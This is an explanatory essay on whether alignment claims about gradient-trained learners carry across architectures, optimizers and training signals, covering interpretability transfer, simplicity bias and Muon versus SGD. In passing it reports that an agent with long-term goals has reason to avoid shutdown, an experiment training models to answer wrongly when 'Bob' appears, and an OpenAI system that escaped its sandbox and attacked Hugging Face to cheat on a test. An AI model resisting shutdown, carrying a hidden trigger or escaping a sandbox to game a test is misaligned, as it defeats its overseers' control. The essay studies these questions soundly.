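# Claims about all gradient-trained learners: how far they carry and what they tell designers

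## What it means to make a claim about every gradient-trained system

Nearly every AI system now in wide use is a neural network. Its behaviour comes from a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve its score on some measure. Engineers write this procedure rather than the behaviour itself. A gradient-trained learner is any system that gets its behaviour this way. Some arguments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, depend only on this procedure and not on the kind of network it adjusts. If sound, such an argument would apply to systems nobody has designed yet, but it might be too general to be of any use to the people designing them.

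### How gradient training works

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The architecture is the form of the computation that uses those parameters to turn an input into an output. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses a mechanism called attention to let each position in a text draw on other positions. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs fall short on the training examples. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

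One parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a number w, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. With squared error, the loss is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8w − 24. Training starts at w = 1, where the model predicts 2 and the loss is 16. The slope there is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05 the new value is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, and the next steps go the same way:

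| Step | w | Prediction | Loss | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 | −3.456 |

The value moves slowly towards 3, which gives the right answer, but each step depends only on the slope at the current value. This makes gradient descent a form of local search. The loss here has only one valley, so local search finds its bottom. A real network's loss has many valleys, and the starting point and path determine which one training ends up in.

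An optimizer is a rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which engineers estimate the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the data. Adam, a common default, adapts the learning rate and keeps a moving average of past gradients, which makes it less likely to stall where the loss is flat, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole family as iterative, local rules that follow the gradient, optionally after a matrix has rescaled or mixed its components.

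*A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) points out that SGD does not specify the system that computes the outputs or the procedure that obtains the gradient. Ordinary deep learning uses a neural network and the backpropagation algorithm, but other choices would also work. Conclusions that follow from SGD alone therefore hold for any choice of system and gradient procedure.

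Reinforcement learning covers cases where there are no correct answers to train on. The system acts, for example by making a move in a game or running a command on a computer, and receives a reward, sometimes only at the end of a long sequence of actions. Training then makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely and the others less likely. In policy gradient methods, this is also a small step along a gradient, taken to increase expected reward instead of to reduce loss.

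Whether designers use a loss or a reward, it is a proxy for what they want. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) explains that designers would like to minimise the network's error relative to the true function but have no access to that function, so they minimise a loss on labelled examples instead. The gap between the proxy and the goal may be small for an image classifier. It can be wider for a coding assistant, whose designers want working software but whose reward may measure only whether some tests passed.

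### Three levels of claim

Some claims about transformers do not extend to other architectures. For example, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) note in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that the computation self-attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. This is a property of attention, so it does not apply to Mamba, a recurrent network that reads text in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size.

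Other claims cover any system trained by gradients. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone if any group built it using "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Lawfare. One of their main reasons is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers, run a fairly simple optimization algorithm over trillions of words, and use whatever system results. Replacing the transformer with Mamba would make this argument neither stronger nor weaker.

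The most general claims are about any optimizer or agent. A familiar one is that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. This claim does not depend on training, so it would also cover a hand-written planning program. Applying it to a particular system still requires showing that the system is an agent with long-term goals.

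Alignment arguments at the middle level mostly start from one of two premises. The first is that a system was "trained by local search on a proxy loss", meaning that its parameters reached their values through small steps, each chosen using the local slope of a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. The second is that a system was "shaped by reinforcement on outcomes", meaning that what it does now depends on which of its earlier actions led to reward. A language model trained with policy gradients to pass coding tests satisfies both. An image classifier trained on labelled photographs satisfies only the first. A dog trained with biscuits satisfies only the second, because no one computes a gradient to train it. The first premise supports conclusions about which of many low-loss solutions training finds, and the second supports conclusions about what the rewarded system comes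 to aim at.

The level matters because builders change their systems, and a safety argument is useful for the next system only if its assumptions still hold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that transformers overtook convolutional networks in computer vision once pretraining datasets had grown far beyond the one million images of ImageNet. A safety case built on the properties of convolutional filters would not have applied to the transformers.

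Google DeepMind wrote its own plan at the middle level, assuming that learning and search, with growing amounts of computation and data, will remain the way to build advanced AI. From this the company concludes that developers need an accurate oversight signal, meaning a judgement of whether a given action was good or bad, even when the system has become more capable than its overseers. If progress within this paradigm stalled, much of the research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also disappear. If a different paradigm took over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and the company says it would have to rethink its approach from the foundations.

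### Whether findings about today's systems carry over

In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for seeking broad principles, using an example from physics. In 1918, Emmy Noether published a proof that each symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere, and energy is conserved because they stay the same over time. The proof covered only classical systems and did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did, and Wentworth thinks it is if anything simpler there. He adds that such principles helped physicists find quantum mechanics by narrowing the range of theories worth considering.

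Wentworth's cautionary example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Chris Olah's team had done admired work on image networks, but by Wentworth's account they restarted from "roughly square zero" when transformers arrived. He advises looking, at a bare minimum, for principles or tools that work on both image and text models, and on both convolutional networks and transformers. He expected the next paradigm in less than five years, and noted that the field had already moved from image classifiers to image generators to language models in the previous ten.

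The later history of interpretability supports about half of this, since "square zero" is fairly accurate for the detailed findings but too harsh for the ideas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the "circuits" programme began with convolutional networks and later expanded to language models. Its central idea, that a network is built from understandable features joined by understandable algorithms, carried over. So did older work on sparse coding, which over decades led to the sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to extract features from language models. But most current techniques were developed around transformers, and descriptions written in terms of attention do not transfer directly back to convolutional networks.

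Paulo and colleagues tested the other direction directly. They took three methods developed on transformers and applied them to two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The first was steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour one way. Steering changed the probability of Mamba's answers by at most 0.15, against 0.2 for a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and for some behaviours it did almost nothing in either. The second was the tuned lens, which reads a model's middle layers as successive guesses at the next word. It worked much as it does in transformers. For the third, the researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then trained simple probes on the models' internal activity in questions without "Bob". The probes could still pick out the correct answer when the model gave the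 wrong one.

The tuned lens is the most instructive of these because its success can be explained. The method needs an architecture in which each layer adds its contribution to a running sum, as in both transformers and modern recurrent networks. It does not depend on attention, so it still works in networks without attention. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) adds a case from circuit analysis. Tools that predate Mamba were enough to partly reverse-engineer how it identifies the person in a sentence who receives something. The paper calls this initial evidence, which seems right for one task in one model.

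Future systems may also differ from current ones in ways that matter more than architecture. Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and AI strategy, worries that most technical safety work studies the particular failings of current language models, while the systems behind a future catastrophe may combine many models with a lot of other software. Gooen compares this to researchers in the 1960s, with transistors but no computers, trying to prepare for future cyberattacks by studying how transistors fail. They would have found real failures, but engineers have since fixed almost all of them, either in the transistor itself or with simple error handling just above it, and the security problems that remained had little to do with transistors. Similarly, a composite system could use some components to check others, and the problems of the system as a whole would be of a different kind.

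Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that misalignment that could end in disaster is most likely to arise inside the opaque, trained components, and much less likely to emerge from the software people write around them. Greenblatt added that a substantial part of the research on language models probably holds for any deep network trained with something like SGD. Gooen welcomed a focus on opaque components, which would be hard to do well but should generalize better than much of the work specific to language models. Gooen still thought the dangerous system could be either a single opaque model or a complicated composite.

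Greenblatt's reply is good if the next system is a different network, and the Mamba results fit it. It is weaker if the next system is a composite of several models, because a group of gradient-trained models is not itself a gradient-trained learner unless someone trains the group as a whole. A claim that holds for every member may therefore be of little use for predicting how they behave together.

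In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Tim Hua argues that alignment research on language models reduces the risk of AI takeover even if the first AI capable of it is quite unlike today's language models. He gives two reasons. First, some of the work transfers directly. Researchers can run a purely behavioural test on any system that produces behaviour, and they can repeat an old experiment on a new kind of AI, provided they can train it. Second, developers will probably use language models to help build, monitor and control later kinds of AI, so it helps if those models are trustworthy.

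Hua also raises the main counterpoint, that other systems may generalize differently. A personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models might still produce a score for another kind of system, but the score might predict nothing about whether that system flatters. This failure is harder to notice than a tool that stops working, as a method for reading a model's written reasoning would if the new system wrote none down. Hua sees some hope in the hypothesis that different AIs trained on the same world represent it in similar ways, but does not claim to know how often such failures would occur.

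The alternatives on Hua's list differ in how well they fit the two premises. A system that learns to pursue goals before it learns much about the world could still be trained entirely by gradients. One that gains most of its abilities by writing to a memory bank, while its parameters stay fixed, only partly fits the first premise. An AI whose weights another AI edits deliberately no longer learns by local search at all. Systems made of several models may already exist. Hua uses the term "model/multi-agent system" for the OpenAI system that escaped its sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

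### Transfer and design content

One way to sort claims about every gradient-trained system is to ask whether they still hold after a change to the system or its training. It helps to change the architecture first, then the optimizer, then the training signal, each separately, because a claim can hold after one change but not after the next.

The optimizer is the easiest of the three to overlook. Pascanu and colleagues argue that it can affect which solution a network reaches, as well as how fast. Many people consider only speed, a habit the researchers attribute to simpler problems where every optimizer reaches the same minimum. In one illustration, they trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in sequence, comparing SGD, a variant of Adam called AdamW, and Shampoo, a method that accounts for how changing one parameter affects the slopes of others.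 Shampoo's network forgot less of the earlier tasks than the other two, and its internal representations took up fewer dimensions, even from an identical starting point. The network is tiny and the researchers compare their examples to thought experiments, but one clear difference is enough to show that "any gradient-trained system" covers more than "any architecture trained with SGD". Muon, an optimizer that has recently come into wide use, is a larger case. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that it lacks SGD's bias towards simple solutions.

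Changing the training signal is more fundamental, since it alters what the system is trained to do. The same transformer, with the same optimizer, can learn to predict the next word of human writing or to earn reward for finishing tasks. A finding about the next-word predictor may depend as much on the human writing as on the gradients.

The other question is what a builder would do differently if the claim is true. An answer has to name a choice, such as a loss, a dataset, an optimizer, or a test to run before release. Google DeepMind gives such an answer when it reasons that, if advanced systems will learn from a signal, developers should work on making that signal accurate where human judgement fails. The argument from "grown, not crafted" bears on whether to build superintelligence at all, but offers little to someone deciding between two training set-ups. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*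 raises a related objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theoretical connection between biological evolution and gradient descent while treating the observed behaviour of language models as weak evidence about the models' motives. A claim that fits whatever current models do cannot help anyone choose between them, although generality is not a fault in itself, and a true claim about future systems might well be hard to test on present ones.

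The two qualities tend to conflict, as the one-parameter model from earlier shows. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) states that each update of gradient descent is guaranteed to lower the training loss if the learning rate is small enough. This holds for any architecture with a smooth loss, as long as the slope is not already zero, but a builder still doesn't know how small the learning rate must be.

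Getting a numerical limit on the learning rate requires an added assumption, that the slope never changes by more than K for each unit the parameter moves. Then any learning rate below 2/K lowers the loss. In the example the slope was 8w − 24, so K is 8 and the limit is 0.25. A rate of 0.05 is safe, as the table showed. A rate of 0.3 takes w from 1 to 5.8 in one step and raises the loss from 16 to 31.36. Designers can use the limit to rule out particular settings in advance.

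The number also depends on the training data and the optimizer. If we keep the model but replace the training example with one that pairs the input 10 with the answer 30, the best value of w is still 3, but K becomes 200 and the limit drops to 0.01. The vague guarantee still holds for the new data, but the rate of 0.05 that worked before now moves w from 1 to 21 and raises the loss from 400 to 32,400. The formula doesn't apply at all to Adam, which rescales its own steps.

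How much an added assumption limits a claim in practice depends on how many real systems violate it. The tuned lens assumes that layers add to a running sum. This narrows the claim in principle, but the transformers and recurrent networks that Paulo and colleagues tested all meet the condition. A limit on the learning rate that depends on the exact training data narrows a claim much more, because it has to be recalculated for each dataset.

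## Do gradient-trained networks prefer simple solutions?

A training set does not determine what a network should do with inputs outside it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small networks on 8,000 examples of a parity task. Each input was a string of 16 bits, and its label recorded whether a hidden set of eight of those bits contained an odd number of ones. Of the 65,536 possible strings, at least 57,536 were not in the training set. Each of these could have had either label, so at least 2^57,536 functions fit the training data perfectly. Both kinds of network that Paren tried learned the intended function and labelled new strings correctly.

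A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one solution among the many that fit its training data. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. Many researchers think it explains why neural networks generalize, meaning they do well on inputs they did not train on. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes two explanations for this bias. The first is based on the architecture. If most parameter settings compute simple functions, even a random choice among the settings that fit the data would tend to give a simple one. The second is based on the learning process, in which gradient descent may reach simple functions before complex ones. Only the second explanation depends on the optimizer, so the two imply different results when engineers replace it.

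### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers use the word for at least four properties of a function:

| Measure | A function is simple if |
| --- | --- |
| Rank | it is a linear map made of few independent input–output patterns |
| Frequency or sensitivity | its output seldom changes when the input changes slightly |
| Description length | a short program can compute it |
| Number of units | a network with few neurons, filters or attention heads can compute it |

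For a function of bits, sensitivity is the sum, over all the bits, of the chance that flipping that bit in a random input changes the output. In a majority vote of three bits, flipping a bit changes the result only when the other two disagree. This happens half the time, so each bit contributes 0.5 and the sensitivity is 1.5.

These measures can rank functions in opposite orders. The parity of a 20-bit string changes whenever any one bit flips, so its sensitivity is 20, the highest possible, while the sensitivity of a random function averages 10. Yet a one-line program can compute parity, while a random function needs a table with about a million entries. The number of units needed also depends on the architecture. A single unit can compute parity if its activation function, the rule that turns its summed inputs into an output, is a cosine. A network with one hidden layer that computes parity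 from the number of ones needs about 20 units if it uses the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Paren lists several more definitions of simplicity and expects most of them to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions. That is plausible for photographs or text, but most of the clean experiments on simplicity bias use carefully constructed functions. A result about rank from these experiments is therefore weak evidence about description length, and even weaker evidence about what goals a system would have.

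### Learning one pattern at a time

The explanation based on the learning process is easiest to follow in a network with two layers of weights and nothing nonlinear between them. In 2014, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived an exact solution for how such networks train, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* repeats the derivation.

The correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data split into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output, and has a strength s. In data about animals, a strong pattern might separate birds from fish, and a weak one might separate two species of bird. The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the weights start out tiny and aligned with the patterns. Each pattern then develops independently of the others. If a is the strength the network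 has learned so far, it changes at the rate

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. The factor (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a is there because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layer. When both are close to zero, neither layer has much of a slope to follow. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, a pattern reaches half its strength at

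t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 gets halfway at about 1.33τ and a pattern of strength 1 at about 3.45τ:

| Time | Strong pattern (s = 3) | Weak pattern (s = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1τ | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 2τ | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3τ | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4τ | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5τ | 3.00 | 0.96 |

At 2τ the network has learned almost all of the strong pattern and almost none of the weak one, so it computes a map of rank one. The loss then hardly changes for a while, because the weights are near a saddle point. The slope is zero there, but the loss still falls in some directions, like the ground at the top of a mountain pass. Training also began near a saddle point, where all the weights are zero. Researchers use the term "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" for this progress from one saddle point to the next.

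The network in this example eventually learns both patterns, so the bias affects only the order in which it learns them. The bias can also affect the final result if engineers stop training early, or if the patterns learned first already fit the data and leave no error to drive further learning. The second case matters more for which solution training finds, because it arises whenever several functions would fit the data.

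### The same stages in other architectures

Stacking linear layers does not let a network compute anything new, so this example could be a special case. Zhang, Saxe and Latham argue that it is an instance of a general pattern in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025). They write a layer as a sum over units, where a unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a filter in a convolutional layer or a head in an attention layer (one of several attention computations that run in parallel). They count a function as simpler if the architecture needs fewer units to compute it.

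The argument begins with the points where a small network gets stuck. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best solution, so its gradient is zero, and the neuron's output weight is 4. A network with two copies of that neuron, with output weights 1 and 3, computes the same function. Its gradients are equal or proportional to those of the small network, so they are zero too. The larger network could do better, but gradient descent doesn't move it from that point, which is a saddle under mild conditions.

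A large network can also behave like a small one for a long time. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. If all 100 neurons in a layer have the same weights, the layer is effectively one neuron wide. Sets of weights like these connect the saddles, so a network that leaves a one-unit saddle by splitting off one unit can travel to a two-unit saddle.

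Randomly chosen weights are never exactly identical, so something has to bring them close to these sets during training. Zhang and colleagues find two mechanisms. In linear networks, the data bring the weights close, as in the table above, because all the neurons turn towards the strongest pattern together. In some other networks, including a simplified form of attention called linear attention, the starting weights are responsible. The units grow at a rate that depends on the square of their size, so the largest pulls away from the rest. The simplest equation for this growth is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.038. The first unit was 25% larger at the start and is now 26 times as large. The network therefore acquires one head while the others stay near zero, and then acquires another.

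The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which the researchers confirmed in simulations. Adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus in the loss, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more of them. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Making all the patterns in the data equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear network, but only shortened those in linear attention.

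The results about stuck points and effectively narrow networks are theorems that cover fully connected, convolutional and standard attention layers at any depth. The account of how training moves between saddles is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks trained with squared error and very small steps. It also requires starting weights close to those of an effectively narrow network. Large random weights don't meet this condition, and with them the loss often falls smoothly instead of in stages. Networks with the S-shaped tanh activation probably do not follow this staged pattern in general either, even from small weights.

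The evidence for deep networks consists of simulations and a partial proof. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deep ReLU networks leave the saddle point at zero. In the best escape direction, the strongest pattern in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other. That is a factor of two by layer 16, which is a bias towards low rank but still far from rank one.

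### What happens when the optimizer changes

Everything so far assumes that each step follows the gradient. The optimizer Muon instead treats each layer's gradient as a matrix, splits it into patterns, and sets all their non-zero strengths to 1 before taking the step. In practice it does this approximately, and to a running average of recent gradients. A direction with a gentle slope then gets as large a step as one with a steep slope.

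The earlier example comes out differently under this rule. In an idealized version, each layer's weight for each pattern grows by one unit per unit of time. Starting from practically zero, both weights equal t after time t, and the learned strength, which is their product, equals t². Both patterns follow this curve until they are complete:

| Pattern | Half strength, gradient descent | Half strength, equal speed | Complete, equal speed |
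| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong (s = 3) | 1.33τ | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Weak (s = 1) | 3.45τ | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The two time scales use different units, so we can compare only the order in which the network learns the patterns, and that order has reversed. At time 1 the network has learned all of the weak pattern and a third of the strong one. It never passes through a stage where it has learned only the strong pattern, so no saddle slows it down, which explains much of Muon's speed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* derives a similar result for linear attention, where all the heads develop together.

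Losing the stages can change what a network learns. In one experiment, researchers added a bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify the image by either the digit or the pixel. They tested convolutional networks on images where the pixel was in the position for a different digit. More of the answers followed the digit after training with SGD, and more followed the pixel after training with Muon. Brightening the pixel reversed the advantage, because it made the pixel the dominant feature, which SGD learns first. Neither optimizer is therefore safer against misleading features in general.

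Two other experiments tested whether networks find a rule shared by several tasks. In one, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output all passed through a common hidden layer, and every pairing used the same underlying mapping. The network trained on 14 of the 49 pairings. It worked on all 49 when trained with SGD, but only on the 14 it had seen when trained with the simplified form of Muon, although both versions reached essentially zero training loss.

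In the other, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed skips, training on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The version trained with SGD then handled the unseen skip of −2 nearly as well as a skip of 2, but the version trained with Muon did badly on it. Controlling which weights learned first helped the Muon version, but presenting the data in a planned order did not.

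The researchers designed these small tasks to show a weakness, and they acknowledge earlier work in which Muon did better on data with rare categories. Learning everything at the same speed helps when something rare matters.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, tested that advantage more closely. Their inputs followed one of three rules, with frequencies of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, among many irrelevant inputs. On the rarest rule, Muon got 67.6 per cent right, against 55.6 for SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, and 56.0 for Adam. They then froze the weights attached to the irrelevant background inputs at their random starting values and trained again. Accuracy on the rarest rule rose to 84.4 per cent for Muon, 84.9 for SGD with momentum and 88.6 for Adam. The rule was as rare as before, so rarity alone cannot explain Muon's lead, which also depended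 on the background weights being free to change.

The same study included parities, which have no simpler part to learn first because no smaller subset of the relevant bits helps with prediction. One small network learned parities of up to eight signals with all three optimizers. At ten signals, accuracy was 84.8 per cent for SGD with momentum, 78.1 for Adam and 75.0 for Muon. At thirteen or more signals, all three were near chance, although an ideal predictor would still have been right more than 90 per cent of the time.

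An optimizer can also make solutions simpler than SGD does. In the experiment by Pascanu and colleagues, the Shampoo optimizer left a network's representations with fewer dimensions. Shampoo rescales gradients with a full matrix, much as Muon does, yet the simplified form of Muon produced a hidden layer of higher rank than SGD's in the task with 49 pairings. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different tasks, and one measured the network's activity while the other measured its weights. But they show that an optimizer's general type is a poor guide to its bias.

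The same team also trained a network on two digits at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network was accurate only on the last pair when trained with Adam, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap.

Pascanu and colleagues conclude that engineers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they want, even if training is slower. One of their example optimizers multiplies each gradient by a power of the size of the weight it applies to. Small weights then barely move, training relies on a few large ones, and engineers can delete the rest with little loss of performance. The paper argues that most theory covers only which functions an architecture can represent, and not which of them training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that changing how a network is parameterized may achieve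 whatever a change of optimizer can, but point out that engineers who fine-tune an existing model can still change the optimizer when they cannot change the architecture.

### Choosing weights at random

The explanation from architecture does not involve an optimizer. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that picks its parameters uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run this procedure on a real network, but it is useful in theory because any bias it has toward simple solutions comes from the architecture.

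Their main theorem is about ReLU networks with D layers of W neurons each and weights inside a fixed range. Suppose the data has no errors and a much smaller network, with d layers of w neurons each, explains it. Then with high probability the random learner is wrong on a fraction of new inputs that is at most about wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples. An output counts as wrong if it misses the true value by more than a chosen tolerance.

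The reasoning compares two volumes of parameter settings. If a setting's function is wrong on a fraction t of inputs, the chance that it gets all n random examples right is (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). Bad settings that fit the data therefore become exponentially rare as n grows.

Good settings are also rare, but their share does not shrink with n. Hiding the small network inside the large one only requires controlling the weights leading into w neurons in each layer. That is about w × W × D weights, and the rest are free. If each controlled weight has to lie within 1/q of its allowed range, the good settings make up at least about q^(−wWD) of the total. They outweigh the bad ones once tn exceeds wWD ln q, so the error rate t falls to about wWD ln q / n. The depth d affects this rate through q, because errors can build up from layer to layer, so a deeper small network may need more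 precise weights.

For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000. The large network has about nine million parameters, so the bound looks thirty times better than one based on parameter count. Taken literally, it implies an error rate of 1 per cent with 30 million examples.

The constants and logarithms matter, though. With ten input variables between −1 and 1, weights in the same range, one output and a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem's formula allows ln q to be as large as 72. Since wWD is 100,000, the bound gives no guarantee until n exceeds 7.2 million, which is close to the parameter count again. The bound also includes a further constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs.

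The theorem is more informative about scaling. If the width rises to 10,000, the parameter count grows a hundredfold to about 900 million, while the 7.2 million grows only tenfold. The bound also adapts to the smallest network that explains the data, even if nobody knows its size. This gives designers a reason not to worry much about making a network too large. The theorem is much less reassuring about label errors. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly Wε, so at width 1,000 one wrong label in a thousand is enough to make the bound vacuous.

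A guarantee for random weights does not show that gradient descent works for the same reason. But earlier work reviewed in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* found that estimates of how often random sampling would produce a given function correlated well with how often SGD found it.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated the effects of SGD and architecture by comparing random networks with SGD-trained ones, all with zero training error, on small training sets. Wider networks generalized better, and Peleg and Hein attribute this to SGD, not the architecture. Deeper networks generalized worse in much the same way whether they were random or trained, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. This fits with *Deep lifts*, whose bound gets worse as either width or depth increases. Choosing at random among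 networks that fit the training data may be enough to generalize, but it does not explain why wider networks do better in practice.

Training can also override a network's initial bias. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on small photographs and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate, every network fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for small starting weights to 58.6 per cent for large ones. Running SGD for 5,000 passes through the data left this gap essentially unchanged, but with Adam or Muon the gap was about four percentage points.

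This result does not show that SGD inherently depends on its starting point, because a standard, well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, random alterations to the images and a penalty on large weights removed the gap and reached 94.2 per cent. The experiment varied only the scale of the weights, so Adam and Muon may preserve other parts of the architecture's initial bias. Still, the result means that nobody can infer a trained network's bias from its architecture alone.

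### How much the architecture matters

Early evidence suggested a strong and widespread bias toward simple solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all learned the simple feature and ignored the complex ones. Scrambling the complex features in the test data did not change their performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance.

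Later work found that the strength of the bias depends on details of the architecture. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for better activation functions. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out examples. The researchers measured complexity by how much a network's output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

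For classifying images, the search barely improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at something very like GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When the networks instead had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a scale, the learned activations did clearly better than ReLU, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, plain networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, while ReLU networks tend towards smoother functions. The standard bias therefore suits the image tasks on which the field developed its methods, but can be a handicap elsewhere.

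Transformers seem to have a stronger bias toward simple solutions than some older architectures. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on functions of bits. They computed each label from a clean string, randomly flipped some of the string's bits before training, and tested the networks on clean strings. When the label was the majority value among a small, odd number of the bits, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels.

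The transformers' success did not extend to most functions. On 3,200 random functions of a few bits each, they came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but generally failed on clean ones, because the best way to predict from noisy inputs is often simpler than the true function.

Suppose the true label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. When all three bits appear as 1, the probability that they are all truly 1 is only 0.7³, or about 0.34. The best predictor for noisy data therefore outputs 0 for every input. Odd majorities and parities are special because noise leaves their best predictor unchanged.

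Any good learner would go wrong in that example, because the simple answer is better on the training data. To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues built a function for which the true rule and a much simpler one scored almost equally well on noisy data. Transformers learned the simple rule. LSTMs also failed, but by memorizing their training examples. When the researchers added a term to the loss that favoured sensitive functions, transformers learned the true rule. This worked only for a narrow range of weights on the term, and it did not help when the simpler rule was much more accurate on the noisy data.

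Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, on parities with noisy labels. Transformers handled the noise better, while MLPs did better on long parities and benefited more from extra data. With ten times as many examples, the maximum string length at which an MLP reliably learned the parity rose from 16 bits to 22.

Extra data could harm a transformer trained for a fixed number of steps. On 18-bit strings, its accuracy on new strings was 76 per cent with 8,000 training examples and 50 per cent, or chance level, with 80,000. With 80,000 examples, its accuracy on the training data was also at chance, so it had not had enough steps to learn. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, the accuracy with 80,000 examples was 100 per cent.

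The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and the learning rates and safeguards against overfitting also differed. However, Peters and colleagues also found that transformers handle noise well, after tuning both of their architectures and adding the noise in a different place.

### What carries over, and what a designer can use

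Learning in stages carries over well between architectures, provided that the optimizer takes small steps along the gradient and the starting weights are small. The mathematics covers several kinds of network and accounts for the exceptions as well as the successes. However, what counts as simple depends on the architecture. A convolutional network adds filters and a transformer adds heads, so the same bias toward simplicity can favour different functions in each. To make a prediction about a new architecture, a designer needs to specify what its units are and which functions a few of them can compute.

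Changing the optimizer weakens the claim more. Muon reverses the order of learning in the linear example, and in small experiments it arrives at different solutions from the same data. This makes it hard to apply results about SGD to large language models, which developers train with Adam or, increasingly, Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* notes that nobody yet knows how to train at that scale with plain SGD. The argument from volumes leaves the optimizer out, so it avoids this problem but cannot predict which of two optimizers will generalize better.

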